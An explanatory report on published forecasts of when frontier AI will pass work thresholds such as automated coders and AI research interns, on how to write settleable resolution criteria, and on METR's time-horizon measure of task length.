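# Will frontier AI pass a series of work thresholds within two years? The forecasts, the evidence and how to score them

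## What is being forecast, and by whom

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software that lets it act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step. For example, a chatbot shown a software bug will suggest a fix, while an agent will search the code for the cause, write the fix, run the tests, and go back to the code if a test fails.

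Because of AI agents, the debate about AI's future is now more about work. An older kind of forecast was about general intelligence, and a system can meet that kind of standard without being much use in an office. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within three years an hour's conversation with an AI would be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person. In their February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel agreed that Amodei had been right but was still disappointed, because he had assumed that any such system could also automate large parts of white-collar work.

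A work threshold is a stated level of useful work that AI systems either have or have not reached by a given date. Forecasters often describe that level with a job title. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in January 2025 that his company would "probably" have an AI that year that could serve as a mid-level engineer, and OpenAI set itself the goal of building an AI "research intern".

### Being able to do work, and being used for it

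The same phrase can refer to several thresholds. Using software as the example, Amodei listed five for Patel, from weakest to strongest: AI writes 90% of the lines of code; it writes all of them; it does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from end to end, including setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos; it does all of today's tasks; and demand for engineers falls by 90%. Amodei had predicted the first in 2025. He calls it "a very weak criterion" and complains that people thought he meant the last. Patel points out that compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines that a computer runs, and nobody thinks they replaced programmers.

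The top rung also differs from the lower ones, which describe what AI does or could do at a keyboard, because demand for engineers depends on what employers decide. Amodei illustrates the gap with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A single developer can start using it at once, but a large company adopts it many months later because it must first complete legal and security reviews, approve the budget and plan the rollout to thousands of developers. Ability, use and economic effect can therefore come at three different dates, so each needs a separate forecast.

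In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that the company's economists "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasted this with Amodei's warnings about white-collar jobs. McCrory's finding covers economic effects up to mid-2026, which was early in the one-to-five-year period Amodei had named. It provides little evidence about what the systems can do.

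### The published sequences

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named one threshold for each year from 2025 to 2027 and stated each with less confidence than the last. He wrote that 2025 "has seen" the arrival of agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world. The first describes something Altman thought had already happened, and the third is barely a prediction, since "may" is compatible with almost any outcome.

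At the start of 2025, Altman wrote that the first agents may "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Newport quotes this passage in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* and asks why it had not come true. The January forecast was bolder than Altman's June statement, which covered what agents can do but not their economic effect.

OpenAI's second sequence has firmer dates. On a company livestream in autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that OpenAI expected AI to be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported at the time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including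 some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system is meant to advance the science of AI "under human supervision". As OpenAI words them, neither step removes people from the process, so an "automated AI researcher" in this sense could arrive well before a company would be willing to do without its human researchers.

That stronger condition is the one that the AI Futures Project uses. The project is a small forecasting group, known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, and its ladder has three main steps:

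- **Automated Coder (AC).** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as an AI such that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** Roughly, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

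AC and SAR each compare AI alone with people alone. A company could prefer the AI and still get more from having both, so reaching AC would not show that human engineers had become useless. SAR differs from AC mostly in "research taste", the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

The project's dates have moved a lot within one year. In April 2026 its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The main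 reason for the change was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. The SAR forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Since AC comes before SAR, the April dates for AC no longer reflect the group's view.

Amodei's claims are the hardest to state precisely because there are so many, on different subjects. On jobs, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported in May 2025 that Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. "Wipe out" is the reporters' paraphrase. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of those jobs over one to five years. "Will" is firmer than "could", but a disrupted job may still exist, and the quoted sentence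 doesn't mention unemployment. By May 2026, Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026) described Amodei as "changing the narrative".

On ability, Amodei forecasts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI at the level of a Nobel Prize winner across many fields, able to work on its own and running in millions of copies. *The Adolescence of Technology*, the same January essay, says this could be as little as one or two years away and "could also be considerably further out". Anthropic had named late 2026 or early 2027. When Patel pressed him in February, Amodei put the chance at 90% within ten years. He also had a "hunch", at more like 50/50, that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three, though headlines tend to leave out the 50/50.

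Amodei's forecast for software has an earlier date. At Davos in January 2026, he said "we might be six to 12 months away" from AI doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do end to end, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The 12 months end in January 2027. But a few weeks later, he told Patel he was highly confident that AI would code end to end in one or two years.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made the most sweeping of the dated claims in a *Financial Times* interview in February 2026. As quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he expects "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", and says most tasks in white-collar computer work "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". Read literally, the second claim goes beyond what AI will be able to do and predicts that it will actually be doing the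 work. Fortune (2026) went further and said law and business graduates would be out of luck in 18 months, but Suleyman, as quoted, refers only to tasks and does not mention job losses.

Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI as AI that "can automate all white-collar work". This sounds like Suleyman's claim, but "can automate" would be true as soon as such a system ran in a laboratory, even if every accountant still had a job.

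Other well-informed people give later dates for similar thresholds. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had put the chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade at 50%, and at Davos he kept to roughly that timeline. The forecast in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) dates from February, before METR found faster progress at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a commentary on the AI Futures Project's November update, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

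The table lists these claims roughly by date. Where a speaker gave a number of months or years, the date in the table is that long after they spoke.

| Threshold | Date | Who said it, and when | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that do real cognitive work | 2025 | Altman, June 2025 | Stated as already true |
| Systems that figure out novel insights | 2026 | Altman, June 2025 | "Will likely" |
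| Automated research intern | September 2026 | Pachocki, autumn 2025, in The Information | Company expectation, no probability |
| AI does most or all of software engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Amodei at the World Economic Forum, January 2026 | "Might" |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disrupted | 2027 to 2031 | Amodei's essay, January 2026, in Axios | "Will", over a wide range of dates |
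| Most white-collar computer tasks fully automated | February to August 2027 | Suleyman, February 2026, in The Decoder | "Will", no probability |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world | 2027 | Altman, June 2025 | "May" |
| SAR | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | "Likely", if no deliberate slowdown |
| TED-AI | Before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% |
| "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 2027 to early 2029 | Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | About 50%; 90% within ten years |
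| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Pachocki, autumn 2025; OpenAI, September 2026 | Company goal, "strong progress" |
| AC | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, April 2026 | Medians, since overtaken |
| AI with all human cognitive abilities | End of the decade | Hassabis at the World Economic Forum, January 2026 | 50% |
| 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 | METR, February 2026 | Central estimate of one model |

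Most of these people work for companies that sell AI or need to raise money to build it. That is a reason to check their claims, though it gives little indication of which way the claims err. Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic does not buy computing power as if its fastest forecast were certain, because an order sized for $1 trillion of yearly revenue would bankrupt the company if revenue came to $800 billion.

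### What the sceptics dispute

People who doubt these dates do not all doubt the same thing.

Nathan Witkin and Ramez Naam argue that test results overstate how well AI does real work. A test needs clear instructions and a checkable answer, but much paid work has neither and depends on knowing the client, the colleagues and what happened last time. Someone who holds this view can accept every published score and still expect scores to rise. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly distinguishes two reasons for expecting human-level AI late: thinking that benchmarks (standard tests of AI) will improve slowly, or thinking that they are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of the start-up Mechanize.

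Patel has tried for years to hand simple text jobs to AI, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and rates its work about seven out of ten. Patel objects that a human editor would start at that level but improve over six months by learning what Patel and the audience like. Amodei replied that a model can learn much of this by reading the relevant history before it starts, as coding agents do with a company's code. Patel suspects that coding is special because its history is already written down.

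MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects AI's ability to rise across a broad range of tasks, but more gradually than the steepest forecasts imply. If so, there would be no year in which AI suddenly became able to do a whole profession's work. Hassabis argues that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because a machine can check the output, while a prediction in chemistry or physics may need a slow experiment to test it. He also thinks AI may still lack one or two things it needs to come up with the right question. Amodei concedes part of this, and his remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

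The third dispute is over economic effect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold that economic effects will lag well behind AI's abilities, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology. Amodei agrees that there is a lag but thinks it could be shorter. He says that once the "country of geniuses" exists, trillions of dollars in revenue might follow in one or two years, or possibly as many as five.

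Patel thinks this explanation understates AI's shortcomings. Hiring people is slow and risky, but employers do it anyway, paying more than $50 trillion a year in wages. An AI worker could read a company's files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. Patel argues that if such a worker could do the job, companies would take it on faster than they hire people, so slow adoption is a sign that it can't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption even of a very capable technology. A flat labour market in 2026 is consistent with both views.

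## Writing a threshold so that it can be settled

Suppose someone predicts that AI will do the work of a junior analyst by the end of 2027. At the end of that year, one person points to a bank where an AI agent writes the weekly market summaries. Another replies that the bank still employs all its junior analysts. Both may have their facts right, but they can't settle the disagreement because the prediction lacks resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened.

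Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", though both phrases are about machines matching people at work. The review also gives the first phrase two meanings. In the summary it means machines that outperform humans at every task, but in a later chapter it means machines that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar.

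The review lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), ranging from doing most economically valuable work to changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Agreeing on one would separate disputes about AI from disputes about what the term means, but it would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

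### Eight choices that move the date

Settling the analyst prediction requires eight decisions: which tasks count, how often the AI must succeed, which human it must match, what it may cost, how much help it may get, whether unreleased systems count, when the deadline falls, and who judges the outcome.

Whoever picks the tasks probably has the most influence on the date a threshold is passed. If an AI company picks them after seeing what its model does well, that date may already have passed. If an employer draws them at random from last month's work, the sample will include tasks with missing data or instructions that changed halfway through, and the date will be later. Success can vary a lot within one job. OpenAI's estimates of its agents' unaided success rates in October 2026 ranged from 25% to 79%, depending on the kind of research task. Letting users choose the tasks also makes success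 rates unreliable to compare over time. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of its agents' improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give them.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member names the tasks in advance. Two of them are rebuilding the interactive web interface of an economic model and moving an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's own website. OpenAI's browser agent did part of the article task before running into trouble with the footnotes. The writer counts a task as done only if the result is good enough to use in practice, and gives AI a 10% chance of doing the article task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

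Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms tend to forecast early dates because a checkable question has to be narrower than the idea behind it, and a narrower target is easier to hit. That is right when narrowing means leaving tasks out. Adding conditions usually makes the date later, because it takes longer for a system to pass four tests than to pass any one of them.

A required success rate of 50% gives an early date and shows that a system can sometimes do the task. An employer usually needs more, especially when each step depends on the last. If a report takes ten steps and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, with no chance to catch its own errors, the whole report will be right only 35% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require about 99% on each step. The criteria should also define success as usable work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly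 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that assignments agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

"As good as a junior analyst" could mean the average one or the best one, in their first week or after a year of learning what the clients want. Matching the newcomer is easier. The date of passing also depends on whether the AI gets the files and past emails that the analyst would have, because the job is harder without them. By 2027 most junior analysts will presumably use AI themselves, so comparing the AI with analysts who work without it gives an earlier date than comparing it with analysts as they actually work.

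Without a cost limit, a system that gets the right answer by making a thousand expensive attempts will count. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, far more than a junior analyst earns in a day, though most researchers ran several agents at once. If the cost is capped at the analyst's pay, no system will pass the threshold until prices fall or the system wastes less effort. The threshold also needs a time limit, because forecasts may otherwise count very slow work. The Epoch AI writer's 10% forecast for 2026, for example, allows the agent to do the job "really slowly".

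Human help can be hard to see. If a person answers one question, corrects a wrong turn, or runs the agent five times and keeps the best result, their contribution is included in the AI's success rate. Banning all help pushes back the date when AI passes the threshold, and may hold it to a stricter standard than any human junior. A workable rule states how much help is allowed. The Epoch AI writer, for example, permits two rounds of comments on one task and none on the others.

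AI companies use their models before they sell them, so a threshold that counts internal systems will be passed earlier. OpenAI was running a model called Astra in its research environments in early August 2026, when it tightened security around the model because of its possible hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. That gap was short, but a safety problem could delay a release much longer without changing what the model can do. But if internal systems count, outsiders have to take the company's word for the result.

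Deadlines can also be badly set. *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, concerns behaviour "in the year 2030" but is scheduled to resolve on 31 December 2029, the day before that year begins. A good question has two dates, one by which the system must exist and a later one by which someone must publish the evidence. With a single year-end deadline, a threshold that AI passes in December will count as missed if the test results come out in February.

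The last things to decide are who judges the forecast and what happens if the evidence never appears. A company judging its own forecast will tend to conclude that the threshold was passed early. Counting missing evidence as a "no" makes the recorded date late and penalizes forecasters because other people didn't run a test. Voiding the question is fairer to forecasters, but it would let a company avoid a bad result by publishing nothing.

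### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI left most of these decisions until after its forecast. On a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman said the company was on track for an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026, as Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. This forecast gave only a job title and a date. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) described a system that would run experiments, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries autonomously, on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that run AI). This account is second-hand and comes from a minor outlet, but it shows how much readers could expect from the job title.

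On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Its definition of the goal covers only well-defined tasks done under a person's direction, though some would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI added that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

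OpenAI got its success figures by having an AI classifier go through researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge the result. The figures exclude sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which may overstate the agents' success rate if hard tasks are more likely to end unclearly.

Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on how one reads it:

| Reading of the goal | Met by September 2026? | Why |
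|---|---|---|
| Does well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them several days long | Yes, on OpenAI's word | OpenAI's own definition, with no minimum success rate |
| Finishes most four-to-eight-hour tasks alone | No | Too many of the successes needed a person |
| Is as useful as a human intern with the same supervision | Unknown | Needs figures for human interns on the same tasks |
| Runs research and makes small discoveries on its own | Not shown | People still judged which ideas and results to pursue |
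| Runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Not shown | The September definition has no hardware condition |

The "no" in the second row follows from OpenAI's number. If more than half of the successes involved an intervention, fewer than half were unaided, so unaided successes were less than half of all attempts even if no attempt failed. OpenAI's later estimate for October, 35% for tasks of this length, is also below half.

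On the third row, OpenAI can fairly argue that human interns need help too, and that needing a supervisor to step in once during a day's work would hardly disqualify them. But the announcement counts interventions without separating one-line clarifications from rescues. The definition also mentions tasks of "a few days", while the intervention figure is for tasks that fit into one working day. The definition sets no minimum number of these longer tasks, so a handful of successes would satisfy it.

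Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Because the goal was only a job title, nobody can show whether OpenAI lowered its standard to meet it. A forecaster who gave the goal a 70% chance in 2025 could now defensibly count it as either met or missed.

### Testing a choice that no company faces

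The AI Futures Project's two research thresholds have a different problem. They are defined fairly clearly, but by what a company would prefer in a situation that will probably never arise. Automated Coder (AC) depends on whether the company would rather lose its engineers or its AI, and Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) on whether it would choose AI researchers over the best human researchers working without AI.

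Defining a threshold by a company's preference is attractive because nobody has to list the tasks. A company weighing the loss of its engineers would have to consider everything they do, including the parts that benchmarks leave out, such as remembering why a piece of code is the way it is. Its preference would also automatically reflect cost.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defined an earlier version of this threshold, the "superhuman coder", partly by quantity. The company had to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it had human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Company staff could count those agents, but there is no special reason to choose 30. The AC definition is somewhat harder to measure but more relevant.

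A real company will keep both its engineers and its AI, so it never has to show which it values more. Laying off its engineers would be strong evidence for AC, but keeping them is not evidence against it. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software with both, 40 with AI alone and 30 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has reached AC, but it would still keep them because losing them would cut its output by 60%. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes AC as able to replace a project's "entire coding staff", which sounds like a much higher standard than this company has met. Anyone betting on AC should first settle which of the two descriptions counts.

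SAR is even harder to observe, because the comparison requires a team of the world's best researchers working without AI, and they now use AI tools every day. If they gave those tools up, their results in the first few months would partly reflect how well they had readjusted.

So forecasters need stand-ins. The AI Futures Project began with the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Lifland and colleagues now say this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. METR found that changing one uncertain setting in the project's model, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049.

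Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. In Kokotajlo's simple version of the forecast, AC arrives when AI makes the company's software engineers 20 times as fast, while the full model uses 32 times. Uplift is closer to the definition than a time horizon is, but it covers only half of the comparison. An uplift of 20 means that engineers without AI would produce a twentieth of what they produce with it. The company would then prefer the AI if AI alone could produce more than that, but uplift doesn't measure what AI could produce alone. Revenue, the project's third method, is the easiest to check and the least related to the definition.

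Asking people is more direct. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The survey had 101 respondents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). AC would require the company's leaders to answer 100% when asked only about software engineers. The 40% figure could overstate how close OpenAI is, since a team can rely for three months on what its former members built and would give up the colleagues it needs least first. The figure could also understate how close OpenAI is, if respondents assumed they could fall back on older models.

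Infobae reported that in another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. AC involves the same choice for a whole department. The poll doesn't settle that larger choice, because a researcher who gives up one engineer still works at a company that has others.

A company could get closer by experiment. It could give some small projects engineers but no AI, give others agents but no engineers, and compare the results after a few months. The weaker group would get less done, so a company racing its rivals is unlikely to try this on more than a few projects.

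For SAR, one candidate is the share of AI research that AI carries out. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink long timelines if AI has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. Infobae reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. The threshold therefore needs to define "substantially automated", because Anthropic could be counted as either about halfway to 50% or at zero.

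Forecasts of AC differ even when they use the same definition and the same model. In August 2026 the three members of the AI Futures Project gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, all assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Without an agreed stand-in for AC, it may never be possible to show that any of these forecasts was wrong.

### A model question

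Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting events nearer than AGI. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived, but questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months would show whose forecasts deserve weight. They also want standard question formats and resolution criteria, so that answers from different platforms can be compared.

The question below restates the junior analyst threshold as an event of that kind. Its cut-offs are judgement calls, and someone with a different purpose might choose others. With 100 tasks, luck matters a little. A system with a true success rate of 80% would pass slightly more than half the time, and one with a rate of 75% would pass about one time in seven. A larger sample would make mistaken passes and mistaken failures less likely, but it would cost more.

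**Will an AI system that any US business can buy by 31 December 2027 complete at least 80 of 100 randomly chosen junior financial analysts' tasks, without human help?**

- Tasks: The judges draw 100 tasks at random from the work records of five employers that have no stake in an AI company. Each task took an analyst with less than two years' experience between four and 16 hours. The analysts did the work after the AI system went on sale, so the system cannot have trained on it. The judges drop only tasks that require someone to be physically present.
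- Success: The same system attempts all 100 tasks, once each. A task counts as a success if a manager who normally reviews such work, and who has not seen the analyst's version or been told who did this one, would use the result without changes.
- Human standard: The system gets the instructions, files and messages that the analyst had. Managers also grade the analysts' own work in the same way, and the judges publish both scores, but only the AI's score decides the answer.
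- Cost and time: For each task, AI use at list prices costs no more than the employer paid the analyst for the hours worked, and the system finishes within 24 hours. A task that goes over either limit is a failure.
- Help: Nobody answers questions, corrects the system or chooses between its attempts once a task has begun.
- Systems: Any AI model and supporting software counts if a US business can buy access without a special agreement. Models that only their developer can use do not count.
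- Dates: The system must be on sale by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. The judges must publish the results by 30 June 2028.
- Decision: Three judges, named before forecasting opens and with no job or investment in an AI company, choose the system to test and apply these rules by majority vote. If they publish no results by 30 June 2028, the question is void.

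## Measuring ability by the length of task completed

The question about junior analysts won't be answered until 2028, and until then we can't use it to tell how close AI systems are to passing. Forecasters also need a scale that can measure today's systems. Most benchmarks work poorly for this because they saturate, meaning that the best systems soon get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, but a score of 60% on the new one isn't comparable to 60% on the old one.

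METR avoids this problem by ranking tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which puts models from 2019 and 2026 on the same scale, in minutes and hours.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks. The original set had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. A computer program scores every answer.

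METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person raises less than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.

Next, METR runs each AI agent about eight times on every task and records each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks scored with a number, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance.

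The last step is to fit a curve. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. Fitting the curve to each agent's results gives *h*, its 50% time horizon, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to 16.

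Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts at each of four task lengths. Its odds of success at each length are its successes divided by its failures. Plotting the natural logarithm of the odds against the logarithm of task length turns the logistic curve into a straight line.

| Time a person needs | Successes out of 50 | Success rate | Log of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 44 | 88% | 1.99 |
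| 1 hour | 33 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 4 hours | 17 | 34% | −0.66 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 12% | −1.99 |

Tasks in each row are four times as long as those in the row before, or two doublings, and the log of the odds drops by about 1.33 per row. So *β* is about 0.66 per doubling. The log of the odds reaches zero halfway between one hour and four hours on a logarithmic scale, so the 50% time horizon is two hours.

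For the 80% horizon, the odds of success must be four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.66 gives 2.1 doublings, so the 80% horizon is two hours halved 2.1 times, or about 28 minutes. Real results don't fit a curve exactly, so the fitting program finds the curve that makes them most probable.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and the gap can be bigger. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* in The Decoder. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

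A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For an employer, this is better than a 50% chance of success on every task only if the reliable third is easy to recognise in advance.

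METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them among themselves. A ten-hour task is more like finding a fault in a complicated system, where each repair exposes another problem and the solver has to remember what has already failed.

### Three versions of the test

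METR has changed its tasks twice as models outgrew them.

| Version | Tasks | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Longest horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, later revised | 170, including 14 of eight hours or more | About 7 months since 2019 | OpenAI's o3: about 110 minutes |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 228, including 31 of eight hours or more | 131 days since 2023; 89 days since 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5: 5 hours 20 minutes at launch; Claude Opus 4.6 later: about 12 hours |
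| November 2026 | Adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | About 3.6 months | Public models: up to 27 hours |

The 2025 paper covers six years of models, from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, to o3. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend, which suggested that progress had sped up since 2024.

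Time Horizon 1.1 made the recent trend look steeper, partly because METR had changed the tasks. METR re-tested 14 models. The estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. With lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though the two calculations used largely the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It considers them better overall but had no strict rule for choosing them.

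By May 2026 this version was running out of hard tasks too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published the harder tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizons of public models at 27 hours. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. Growing from one hour to 27 takes nearly five doublings. At that pace they would take about 17 months, a little less than the 20 months that had passed.

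The 27-hour figure comes from the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so it isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which came from a different test. It is also a 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon were four to 11 times shorter, as it was for earlier models, it would be between two and a half and seven hours. A forecast that AI would finish "a day's task" by the end of 2026 could therefore be right at a 50% success rate and wrong at 80%.

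### Why the estimates are noisy

METR's best estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 95% interval of about five to 66 hours, which means the model can sometimes do somewhere between most of a day's work and more than a week's. David Rein of METR called the estimate "extremely noisy".

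The main cause is a shortage of tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of failures. Without them, it has to extend the curve beyond most of its evidence, and the estimate depends heavily on the slope. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of four-hour tasks and METR has few longer ones. With the slope from the invented example, 0.66 per doubling, the 50% horizon is about 10 hours. With a slope of 0.3, it is about 28 hours, and the results on a handful of long tasks can determine which slope METR estimates.

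METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. Doubling the number of long tasks helped narrow the intervals. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

METR also had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR gives this and the small number of very long tasks as reasons not to take the 12-hour figure literally.

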